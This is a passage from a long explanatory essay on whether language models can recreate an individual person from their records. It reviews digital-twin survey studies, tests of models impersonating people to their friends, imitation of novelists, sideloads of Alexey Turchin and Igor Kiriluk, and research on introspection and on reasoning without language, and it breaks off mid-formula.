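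Most of the answers it found were about people's circumstances or how they saw themselves. On political and moral questions, the transcripts contained an answer or a basis for one only about a quarter of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the interview twins scored 0.46 for facts and behavior but only 0.27 for social and moral attitudes. They did worse on attitudes because the interviews revealed less about what people believed than about how they lived. People were about as consistent in their own answers on both, at 0.63 and 0.62, so the gap wasn't due to them being less sure of their attitudes.

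When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview transcript, leaving roughly 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth provided about three quarters of the full transcript's improvement over predictions from demographic facts. But because the cuts were random, the remaining text still touched on many subjects. Removing everything about politics would probably have reduced accuracy more on political questions.

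Another version replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary that kept the facts but dropped the person's wording. The twins still matched 68.7% of answers, so the verbal habits that help programs recognize an author contributed very little to their accuracy. Good notes would probably be enough to predict the schoolteacher's opinions.

In the games, however, the interviews did not make predictions more accurate. In one game, you decide how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. With all choices put on a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave a typical error of 0.28. The interview twins also had an error of 0.28, and the demographic twins had 0.27. When people made the same choices again two weeks later, the typical difference from their first choices was 0.21. Claude found no transcript in which the person stated how they would play, and found a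 basis for inferring it only 5.5% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake.

The interview twins also did not use some of the information in the records. The group gave Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, the same interviews and survey answers that Claude had. It matched 69.0% of answers before fine-tuning and 75.2% after fine-tuning on other participants' answers to the same questions. When it was fine-tuned with only demographic facts, it matched 62.2%, so most of the benefit came from learning how to use the personal records. Here, one model found a trace that another had missed. But the method needs answers to the same question from hundreds of other people, and nobody can now survey the schoolteacher's contemporaries about votes for women.

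Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people. The interviews are private, so outsiders can't build twins from them.

### Five hundred questions

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University surveyed 2,058 Americans to create a dataset that anyone could use. Each person spent nearly two and a half hours answering questions over four rounds. The first three rounds had 500 questions. More than half came from personality tests, and others measured reasoning, knowledge and economic preferences. There were also 48 questions from well-known experiments on errors of judgment, and 40 on whether people would buy a product at a given price. The fourth round repeated the judgment and purchase questions.

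The group withheld the experiments, built twins from the other answers and tested whether they could predict what each person had done. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that the twins' average accuracy was 72%, or 88% of people's consistency with their own answers.

That looks much like the Stanford result, but Peng and colleagues give two reasons for caution. The first study had no demographic twins for comparison, so nobody could tell how much of the 88% came from the personal records. The experiments were also famous, so the usual answers probably appear many times in a model's training data. In one of them, participants read a description of a woman named Linda and judge how likely it is that she is a bank teller.

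### Nineteen new studies

For a harder test, Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics, luxury goods and hiring, and 1,784 took part. Before starting, the researchers preregistered (publicly listed) the 164 outcomes they would measure, including how willing people were to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. The twins ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a prompt of about 128,000 characters for each person.

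Accuracy here depends on how far the twin's answer is from the person's:

accuracy = 1 − (size of the error) / (range of the scale)

If someone chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. For each outcome, the group also calculated the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers. This individual-level correlation is high if the people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

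| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| The same generic prompt for everyone | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| The full record | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Random answers score 63% on this measure, so 75% is much less impressive than it sounds. The full record added 1.4 percentage points to the accuracy of the generic prompt and only 0.2 to that of the demographic twins, which could easily be chance. It helped more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.20 still accounts for only 4% of the variation between them. (The generic prompt has a correlation above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

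*Science Advances* published the study in 2026. The abstract of that version, also on The Living Library, gives the same 164 outcomes and average correlation.

### Accurate about everyone, informative about no one

A twin can be 75% accurate and yet barely distinguish one person from another. Suppose half of all people answer 4 on a seven-point scale and half answer 5. A program that always predicts 4 is off by half a point on average, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5/6, or 92%, even though it can't tell people apart because it gives everyone the same answer.

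Now suppose opinion is more divided, with half of people answering 3 and half answering 6. A program that always says 4 misses the first group by one point and the second by two. Its average error is 1.5 points and its accuracy is 75%.

Suppose the twins do a little better than this. Each twin says 4 if the record suggests that its person is in the low group and 5 if it suggests the high group, and the twins pick the right group 60% of the time. They miss by one point when they are right and by two when they are wrong:

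average error = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

accuracy = 1 − 1.4/6 = 77%

correlation = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2

The twins now have some real information about each person, but their accuracy has risen by less than two percentage points. The Columbia studies had a similar result.

The correlation can also improve a lot while accuracy hardly changes. In one study, people rated how much they felt a lack of control. The full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people who rate themselves 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

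Correlation is more useful than accuracy for judging whether a twin recovers a person, because a program can get high accuracy from the prior alone. But the correlation would be no lower if every twin in a study answered one point too high. Neither measure shows whether a twin would convince the person's friends, or change its mind when the person would.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also describe five patterns in the twins' errors. The first two are that twins stay too close to the model's generic answers and to demographic stereotypes. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers were on average 0.25 away from its own person's, 0.18 from the generic prompt's and 0.13 from the demographic twin's. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* describes the second problem as answering like an average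 woman instead of an individual one.

Some of this is expected, because good predictions vary less than the answers they predict. With nine noisy letters from one writer, the best guess about that writer's attitude was halfway between what the letters suggested and the general average. If the best available evidence has a correlation of only 0.2 with people's answers, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary a fifth as much as the answers do. Making the twins vary as much as people do would make them more realistic as a group but less accurate about each person.

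For comparison, Park and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on survey answers, and its predictions varied 0.85 times as much as people's answers. The twins with interviews or survey answers varied between 0.83 and 0.87 times as much, which is about what one should expect. The demographic twins varied less than expected, at 0.70 times as much.

The Stanford twins' opinions were too consistent with one another, which should worry anyone trying to recover a person. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.38 among twins that had both the interview and the survey answers. Some of the excess is natural, because a predictor has to fill gaps with views that usually go together. But people often hold views that don't. If the schoolteacher was radical about women's wages and conservative about the church, her twin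 might well be more consistent than she was.

The third distortion is that the Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. One explanation is that models are trained on less text by and about everyone else. But the Stanford data suggest that inconsistency in people's own answers matters too, because people with the least education and income changed their answers most over two weeks. The best twins' accuracy varied by education and income no more than people's consistency did.

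Fourth, the twins' answers were biased. They were more likely than their human counterparts' answers to describe people as fair and trustworthy, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for other people's healthcare and more comfort with algorithms that screen job applicants. The twins also did worse on questions where one answer makes a better impression than the others, apparently because they tended to choose that answer.

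Finally, the twins were too knowledgeable and too rational. They tended to get factual questions right when their human counterparts didn't. In a new experiment, they didn't show the usual human tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected. They showed it strongly in a classic version of the experiment, probably because the result was in the model's training data. A twin of the schoolteacher might similarly display the famous prejudices of 1890 but correctly answer chemistry questions that nobody alive then could have answered.

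### Why the two groups got different results

The Stanford and Columbia groups partly measured different things, which may partly explain why the Stanford twins seem to work well and the Columbia twins badly. For personality, Park and colleagues at Stanford mainly report whether a twin reproduces the pattern of one person's five traits, such as being more agreeable than anxious. The interview twins scored 0.83 on this, but many people have similar patterns, and even the demographic twins scored 0.73. When the Stanford group instead calculated the correlation across people, as the Columbia group did, the interview twins' score fell from 0.83 to 0.56 for personality and from 0.48 to 0.11 for the games.

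That can't be the whole explanation. On the General Social Survey, the interview twins' correlation across people was 0.57 for questions with ordered answers and 0.65 for yes-or-no questions. These figures are higher than ordinary correlations would be because they estimate the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, but even allowing for that, they are far above 0.20.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how closely the records were related to the questions. The Stanford interviews and the survey both covered work, religion and politics. The Columbia records were mostly personality and reasoning tests, while the new studies covered topics such as online advertising and hiring software. On tasks less related to the interviews, such as the games, the Stanford twins did worse than the average Columbia twin.

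The format of the record seems to matter less, since interviews and questionnaires did equally well overall at Stanford, although interviews predicted people's circumstances better and other survey answers predicted their attitudes better. The choice of model probably isn't the main reason either, because the first Stanford twins ran on GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1.

Noise in people's answers also holds the Columbia figure down. In the Stanford games, people's choices had a correlation of only 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later, and correcting for noise raises the interview twins' score from 0.11 to 0.19. The Columbia figure has no such correction. If people's answers in the new studies had a correlation of 0.5 with their answers on a second occasion, the corrected figure would be

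0.197 / √0.5 ≈ 0.28

This is better, but still weak.

### Longer descriptions and other settings

More detail about a person helps only if it adds something new. Peng and colleagues replaced their 128,000-character records with summaries about a tenth as long, containing results such as where the person ranked on each personality trait. The twins predicted answers about as well as before, which fits the Stanford results with shortened interviews. Combining the Stanford interviews with survey answers helped, however, presumably because each contained information that the other lacked.

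Richer descriptions can also do harm. DAPLab, a Columbia lab that works on these twins, reports that they make simulated results more politically progressive, an effect it calls a "blue-shift". One of the lab's papers is about descriptions written by language models, and details that a model makes up could easily reflect its own leanings. The Stanford records came from real people and didn't cause this shift. On 92 questions related to ideology, the twins with the most information were only 0.01 standard deviations more conservative than the people they represented.

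The Columbia group also tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on their own dataset. Centaur, a model trained to predict human behavior in experiments, did worse than GPT. The best overall results came from ordinary GPT-4.1 with the temperature lowered from 0.7 to zero, which raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.23. This makes sense because a higher temperature adds random variation unrelated to the person. At Stanford, a trial on 64 participants found no difference in accuracy between several prompts and amounts of reasoning. These settings had small effects compared with the choice of what to ask people beforehand.

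### Records that nobody asked for

All these records came from people answering questions. The Stanford interviewer raised religion and politics with everyone, and could follow up when an answer was vague. In the Columbia questionnaires, people had to take positions on topics many of them would never write about. Neither study measured how much of this information a person's ordinary writing contains.

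The schoolteacher's letters have about 18 times as many words as a typical Stanford interview, but no interviewer took her through a list of subjects. She may have written thousands of words about the chapel roof and none about politics, so a twin built from her letters could do much worse than 69% on a survey of her opinions. But letters written over decades may also show quarrels, doubts and changes of mind that she would never have mentioned in a two-hour interview.

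Park and colleagues mention earlier work in which a model predicted people's later behavior from a record of their everyday computer use, collected in the background with their consent. Such a record is closer to what a dead person leaves behind, but it mostly shows what people did. To test beliefs directly, researchers would need living volunteers willing to hand over years of old emails or diaries. The researchers could build one twin from each person's writing and another from an interview of the same length, then ask the volunteers and both sets of twins questions that neither record was designed to answer.

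## Can a model pass for one person among people who know them?

Friends can judge a model of someone by reading its replies or chatting with it, without using a questionnaire. Since 2025, several groups have tried this with models built from private messages that people had not written for research.

### Ten years of one person's messages

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built models of one volunteer from about ten years of private messages. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a written conversation. After removing sensitive details and replies with almost no content, the group had about 1.16 million tokens for training. The volunteer then answered 60 questions. Half were small talk, such as what news the volunteer had seen recently, and half were about opinions, such as whether the volunteer cares more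 about facts or opinions when reading the news.

Five versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, answered the same questions. The group fine-tuned one version on the messages. Two used retrieval, in which a program finds stored material related to the question and adds it to the prompt. The other two combined retrieval with fine-tuning.

For each question, judges saw the real reply and the five generated ones in random order, and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written them. A judge guessing at random would rank the real reply first one time in six. Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read only a short profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographics.

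The strangers often preferred the model's replies to the volunteer's own. Their favorite was a retrieval version without fine-tuning, which clearly beat the real replies. The friends ranked the real replies first most often and liked the versions without fine-tuning least, including the strangers' favorite. This makes sense because strangers can only judge whether a reply sounds like something such a person might say, and a model can produce replies like that from what it has learned about people in general.

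The friends' preference for the real replies over the best model's would arise by chance only about six times in a thousand if every ranking were independent. But the rankings came from seven people judging one volunteer, so the evidence is weaker than that.

### Style from training, opinions from search

Among the friends, the versions that combined fine-tuning with retrieval did best, beating retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61%. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly helped with small talk, where length and tone matter, while retrieval helped more with opinions. This is probably because a habit such as writing short replies appears in thousands of messages, so training picks it up easily. An opinion may appear in only two or three messages, too few to affect training much, but a search can still find them.

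The study doesn't separate opinions the volunteer had already stated in a message from opinions the model had to infer. Looking up a stated opinion is useful but much easier than inferring one.

The published examples also show how hard it is to score opinions. The volunteer preferred big cities to small ones, as did three of the four versions with retrieval, but a great many people would give the same answer. Asked about favorite films, one version answered mysteries and science fiction, another action and fantasy, and a third mostly science fiction. The group uses these replies to illustrate style and substance but doesn't report what the volunteer likes, and a reply can be wrong about a person's taste even if it mentions a film from a real message.

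To find out how much history was useful, the group gave the best combined version between one and ten years of messages, starting from the most recent. Its scores rose until about eight years, then levelled off and fell slightly. The group suggests that the oldest messages contain habits the volunteer has since dropped. But friends didn't judge this part, and the scores only measured how many words the replies shared with the real ones. If the volunteer had written "I love big cities", then "I hate big cities" would match three words out of four, and "Give me London any day" would match none. So the plateau may reflect something about vocabulary, but it doesn't show that eight years of messages is enough to learn someone's opinions.

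The biggest limits are that only one volunteer took part and that the model was very small by today's standards. A better model might find the same past message and infer something from it that this one missed.

### Three minutes of chat

Live conversation lets friends ask follow-up questions. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) modeled 12 people and had 114 participants hold three-minute chats with someone they knew or with a model of that person. Participants then said whether they had been talking to a human or an AI.

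| Who was chatting | Judged human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a sample chat and memories | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memories | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memories | 35% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full record | 42% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the full record, with memories | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

The Llama model used here has only 8 billion parameters, yet after fine-tuning it did better than much stronger models that were only prompted. The prompted models were too polished and enthusiastic. As in Guo's study, memories seemed to help on personal topics and hurt slightly on impersonal ones, though neither difference was large compared with the margin of error.

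The test is noisy, since real people failed to convince their friends and relatives 29% of the time (last row of the table). Participants who texted the person more often were more accurate, but being closer to the person did not predict accuracy, and even siblings did badly if they rarely texted. So participants were largely recognizing how the person texts. The most reliable way to expose a model was to ask about something current, such as the Super Bowl halftime show or conditions where the person was. Such questions can expose a model even if it has all of the person's opinions right.

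*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) added a human impostor for comparison. In the game, an interrogator chats with two players under false names. One is the interrogator's friend, and the other pretends to be that friend. Ten groups of three students who knew each other played 30 games, and interrogators found the real friend in 17 of them, hardly better than chance.

The group then built a model of the lead author with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in 2024. The model drew on an archive of 434,085 messages, 39% of them his, along with a short autobiography, a personality test and notes on his style. His friends chose the model over another friend imitating him in 7 of 10 games, but they chose the author over the model in 13 of 20.

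The model's win over human impostors could easily be luck, since a fair coin lands heads at least 7 times in 10 about 17% of the time. The other result is compatible with friends recognizing the author anywhere from 43% to 82% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues say their samples are too small to settle either question.

The game also gave players little chance to show their beliefs. They discussed problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the rules discouraged personal questions. In the all-human games, players mostly judged by word choice, typing habits, and how organized or outgoing someone seemed, and rarely by values. Friends who doubted the model complained of too many emojis and repeated phrases. One noticed that it ignored an insult when the author would have pushed back, a clue that has more to do with his character than the emojis do.

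### A model of Daniel Dennett

An earlier experiment tested philosophical answers instead of chat. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without selecting the best ones. Participants then tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five, with a 20% chance of guessing correctly at random.

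Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the model's 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected about 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs scored 48%, and ordinary participants scored close to 20%. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own.

Schwitzgebel's group said that this was not a Turing test, and the judges couldn't question the model. Dennett would have disagreed with some of the model's answers, yet an expert who chose one of these had found it plausible as something he might write. Misrepresenting a philosopher's views is a serious failure, and counting fooled judges doesn't measure it. The ordinary participants' scores, like those of the strangers in Guo's study, mainly show that it is easy to sound like a person whose work the judge hasn't read.

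### Writing like a novelist

Later models imitate authors' prose much better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers from leading American writing programs competed with language models at imitating 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Each imitation was at most 450 words. Humans and models got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Readers then compared a human's imitation and a model's with the author's own passage and chose the one closer in style, without knowing which was the model's.

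At first, readers with training in writing strongly preferred the human imitations. The group then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, trained readers chose the model's imitation about 74% of the time, and general readers about 80%. More training text made no noticeable difference among these authors.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same reversal. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the model's writing in 62% after it. In interviews with 21 of the writers, many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good human writing from a model's.

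Some of the improvement came from losing habits common to AI writing. A detection program flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models, which used fewer clichés. Dropping clichés would bring a model closer to almost any good novelist. But the human imitators didn't sound like AI either and still lost, so the models must have learned a good deal about each author's style.

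Chakrabarty and colleagues cut each book into passages, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the models to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. The test instructions also supplied the contents, so the models didn't have to learn what the author would say. Readers used the author's own passage as a reference and never had to pick it out, so a model only had to beat another imitator.

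Matching someone's style is weaker evidence of recovering their mind than matching what they would say, because a model could argue either side of a question in Atwood's prose. Style is also easier to learn, because a novelist's complete works contain thousands of examples of how she ends a sentence and perhaps nothing about her views on inheritance tax. The Stanford digital twins predicted people's answers almost as well without those people's own wording as with it.

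Matching a person's unusual opinion is better evidence than matching their writing style. A model that correctly predicted the schoolteacher's support for votes for women would have learned something about her that even a perfect imitation of her condolence letters could not show.

### Building a sideload

Some people have tried to model a whole person, living or dead, without running controlled tests. They give a language model a long file of facts and writings and call the result a sideload, a word from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. *Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) describes how Alexey Turchin, who works on digital immortality, made one of himself in about a month.

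Turchin starts with general instructions, including around 30 rules, that tell the model to simulate a person and to write out the person's thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as speech. Turchin then adds a file of facts, with the most predictive ones first. Someone's age and native language, for example, affect nearly everything they say, while the name of an old literature teacher matters only if somebody asks. Turchin's own fact file is about 300,000 tokens long. A second file contains about 800,000 tokens of memories, mostly from 15 years of diaries, and a third contains chat logs as examples of style. Turchin then questions the sideload and corrects it, adding facts where it gets something wrong and rules where it sounds wrong.

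Turchin estimates that the sideload gets 70% of facts right, captures 20% of what he calls his "vibe", and produces almost no original insights. The 70% is probably too high because, as Turchin points out, he knew which questions to expect and had already written answers to them. He suggests blind tests in which friends compare real and generated texts, but mentions showing samples to only two friends.

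The faults Turchin lists are more useful than the percentages. The sideload was cruder than he is, apparently because of stereotypes about Russian men of his age. It was duller, recited facts like a database, and started to sound like an AI assistant when questions got hard. It also had too much knowledge, since it could go through all of his memories at once. The Columbia twins had similar problems with stereotypes and excess knowledge, so these faults are probably not specific to Turchin's method.

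A person who keeps correcting a sideload may also start to imitate it. Turchin's sideload once traced his interest in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits with technology, to events in kindergarten. He found the explanation logical but had never thought of it before. It might be true or merely plausible. If Turchin comes to believe it, his agreement with the sideload won't show whether the explanation was right to begin with.

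### Igor Kiriluk

In January 2026, Turchin began a sideload of his friend Igor Kiriluk, a Russian scientist and transhumanist who died suddenly in 2022, aged 47. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes the project. The file on Kiriluk has about 4,000 pages, or 3 million tokens. It includes 2,000 pages of private messages, 1,300 pages of scientific publications, and memories and recordings from his mother, who agreed to the project.

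Each reply goes through about 25 steps. Claude plans the reply, Gemini drafts it, and Claude edits the draft, because Claude alone wrote too cleanly and Gemini alone drifted out of character. Other programs keep a long-term memory, choose a mood, and place Kiriluk in an imaginary garden with a cat that his mother asked for.

A few close friends say they "feel him". One wrote that the model "conveys the style, slang, and area of interests with high accuracy". Other people reacted badly, mostly because of their religious beliefs or views about consciousness. Turchin admits that much of the data is missing, that the sideload often forgets things, and that it keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD. Someone has to correct its errors by hand every day. An early version would accept that one of his articles had come out months ago, then keep saying he should finish it.

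The friend's praise is for style and interests, which are the easiest things to copy, and the friends knew they were talking to a model. The project began after one of them dreamed that the sideload existed. Turchin thinks users supply some of the feeling themselves, through empathy. In *Wade Test* (Choudhury, 2024), employees correctly identified answers from an AI trained on their chief executive's messages 59% of the time. They rated answers as less helpful when they believed an AI had written them.

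Friends also help to build the model they are judging. When they correct the Kiriluk sideload, their corrections go into a file that it reads before every later reply, so they may be impressed to hear their own memories repeated. A program picks some of the lifelike details at random, including health complaints such as the spikes in blood sugar that the sideload mentions in a post about its life in the garden. Once diabetes has come up, the program stops it from coming up again for 25 messages.

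Case reports like these show that one person can now build and run such a system for a little over $100 a month. They also show what goes wrong, and a fault is probably real if friends who hope the system works still notice it. They can't show how often the replies match what Kiriluk would have said, or whether using his 4,000 pages works better than using a short description of a Moscow scientist with the same interests.

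### A better test

A better test would use many volunteers and set each person's archive aside before anyone wrote the questions. The questions would cover opinions that the archive never states and that people like the volunteer disagree about. Volunteers would answer twice, as in the digital-twin studies. A model with the volunteer's archive, the same model with a similar person's archive, and a close friend of the volunteer would each try to match the volunteer's answers.

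Other friends would then try to pick out the real answers from an unlabeled set. They would see half of the answers as written and half after an editor had rewritten them in the same plain style. If the model's answers fooled friends only in their original wording, the model would have captured little beyond the volunteer's style. Researchers could also compare the model's opinions directly with the volunteer's, so that a well-phrased wrong answer would still count as wrong.

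Wellyanto's group played 20 games. If friends really can pick the volunteer over the model 65% of the time, a study needs about 85 independent games to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that they can't tell the difference, by estimating their success rate to within 5 percentage points of 50%, would take nearly 400.

Dead people can't answer new questions, but researchers can withhold some of their writing from a model and test it on that. They could remove every passage about temperance from the schoolteacher's letters, build a model from the rest, and compare its opinions on temperance with hers. Turchin could rebuild his model of Kiriluk without the last year of Kiriluk's messages, then have it reply to what people sent Kiriluk that year. The best judges would be friends who had never seen Kiriluk's real replies.

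## Does text show how a person reasons?

Suppose the schoolteacher wrote to the county newspaper in favor of closing the public houses on Sundays. She argues in her letter that Sunday belongs to God and that men spend on drink the money that should feed their children, but she doesn't explain how she came to think the public houses should close. Perhaps a pupil fainted from hunger one Monday, and she was already furious with the publican when she began looking for arguments. Or perhaps her father said the same thing every Sunday of her childhood and she never considered the alternative.

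Published prose is a poor record of how its author reasoned. The author of a letter to a newspaper may have started with a paragraph about wages, then discarded it because it didn't support her point. She may have put scripture first because many people in her county went to church, though she cared more about children's welfare. The editor may have cut the one sentence in which she admitted a doubt. A model trained on the printed letter learns the order in which she presented her thoughts, which may not be the order in which she had them.

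Private writing keeps more of the false starts, but it can be harder to follow. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, cite research by Werner and Kaplan on how people describe things for their own later use. These descriptions are compact and full of references that only the writer understands, and it takes extra work to make them clear to others. If the schoolteacher writes only "Hale again. Just like Father" in her diary, the entry may be closer to her thinking than anything she sent to the newspaper, but a program could do little with it.

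### Can people report their own reasoning?

An honest writer could fill this gap only if she knew how she reached her views. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, doubted that people usually know this. In one of their experiments, 52 passersby in a store compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

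Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior much as an outsider would, by thinking of something that could plausibly have caused it. In another of their experiments, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no measurable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same thing, so reading the description gave students no special knowledge of how it had affected them.

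If people's explanations come from shared ideas about what causes what, a language model can learn those ideas from everyone's writing. It could then give the same reasons the schoolteacher gives for closing the public houses without having learned anything about how she thinks.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have mattered less than something the shoppers did mention. The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them during a decision and told them to pay attention to it.

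Ericsson and Simon used this kind of difference to defend verbal reports. They argued that people can report whatever currently has their attention, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem only has to voice thoughts they already have. But someone who explains a choice afterwards may need to guess, because they may never have noticed the real cause. The shoppers probably never thought about which pair was on the right, so they had no such thought to remember.

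Ericsson and Simon also argue that if people say they solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals, that proves little, since anyone could say so. But if they immediately name a particular goal that fits the problem and the other evidence, it is hard to explain how they could do so without remembering it. By the same standard, "I meant to sign the petition until I saw it would close the reading room too" would tell us more about the schoolteacher's reasoning than "I have thought long about this."

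Smagorinsky objected that speaking changes the thinking it is supposed to reveal, because putting a thought into words develops it further. Ericsson and Simon replied in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) by contrasting thinking aloud with describing or explaining one's thoughts. They had argued in their earlier paper that talking affects thinking only if the instructions ask for information the person would not otherwise have attended to.

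Even if they are right, their defense hardly applies to letters and essays, whose writers are nearly always explaining themselves to somebody. Ericsson and Simon also note that repeated thinking becomes automatic, which leaves fewer steps to report. So the schoolteacher might have had the least to say about how she reached the opinions she had held longest.

Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The participants then rated how much each feature had counted. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting statistical models to the choices. On average, a person's reported weights had a correlation of 0.80 with the estimated ones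 in one version of the experiment and 0.86 in another. The correlation was 0.57 when people chose between films instead.

People knew less about how they had combined the features, such as whether they had ignored all but the most important one. Between 35% and 47% described their method correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observers for accuracy. On average, the observers' estimates correlated with the weights at only about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who made the choices must have known something that an observer could not learn from the choices alone, which is the opposite of what happened with the Updike readers.

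Both results can be right. Morris's group told people in advance to pay attention to how they chose, then gave them a list of features to rate. People may know how much they care about a kitchen without noticing that they favor whatever is on the right. The schoolteacher could probably have said how much scripture and hungry children each mattered to her, but perhaps not how much her dislike of the publican swayed her. If she were alive, it would be worth asking her to rate her reasons. A program that has only a record of what she did and said is closer to the position of the observers.

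### Thinking without words

Some reasoning may never take the form of words. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review studies of people with severe aphasia, whose brain damage has destroyed much of their ability to use and understand language. Some of them can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems, make plans and work out what someone else believes. Brain scans of healthy people show that the areas that respond to language are mostly inactive during such tasks. Other people reason badly after brain damage but keep full command of language, so fluent prose is not a reliable sign of good reasoning.

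Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested logical reasoning in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. Two patients who did no better than chance at understanding sentences solved 25 and 26 of 30 visual pattern puzzles, and could also work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. In healthy volunteers, neither finding such rules nor drawing logical conclusions engaged the brain's language areas.

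In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull replies to Fedorenko's group that language creates thoughts, and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. His argument rests on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (Hino, Umejima and colleagues, 2025) offers experimental evidence from brain scans of 18 native users of Japanese Sign Language as they solved puzzles made only of pictures. Several language areas were more active when participants chose the missing scene of a story than when they chose the missing piece of a picture.

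Activity in a brain area doesn't show that a task depends on that area. Hino's group believe their comparison rules out inner speech as the explanation, but people seem more likely to tell themselves a story when they look at one. The patients are a better test of what reasoning requires, but they are few and had used language for decades before losing it. Fedorenko and colleagues answer this partly with deaf children who grew up with little or no language. These children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late.

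A middle position is that people can reason without words but sometimes find them useful. *Language as a revisable control representation in human and artificial systems* cites experiments in which people switched between tasks while prevented from talking to themselves. Blocking inner speech slowed their switching when the cue for the next task was an obscure letter, but not when it was a word that named the task. Inner speech may have helped them remember what to do.

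None of the tasks in this research involved forming a political opinion. Language may play a larger part in that than in arithmetic, because sermons, slogans and speeches reach people as words. But if Fedorenko's group is even mostly right, a person's writing is a report on their reasoning, not the reasoning itself. In that case, someone could still infer how the person reasons, much as a chess player's plan can be inferred from their moves, but a program couldn't recover the process just by copying the steps on the page.

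### Same opinion, different reasons

One way around these problems is to watch what changes a person's mind. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each rate their support for security cameras on their street at 3 out of 10. Ruth worries that the police will keep footage of innocent people. Daniel thinks cameras waste money because they don't stop burglars. Suppose both opinions follow the same formula:

support = 7 − p × R − w × U

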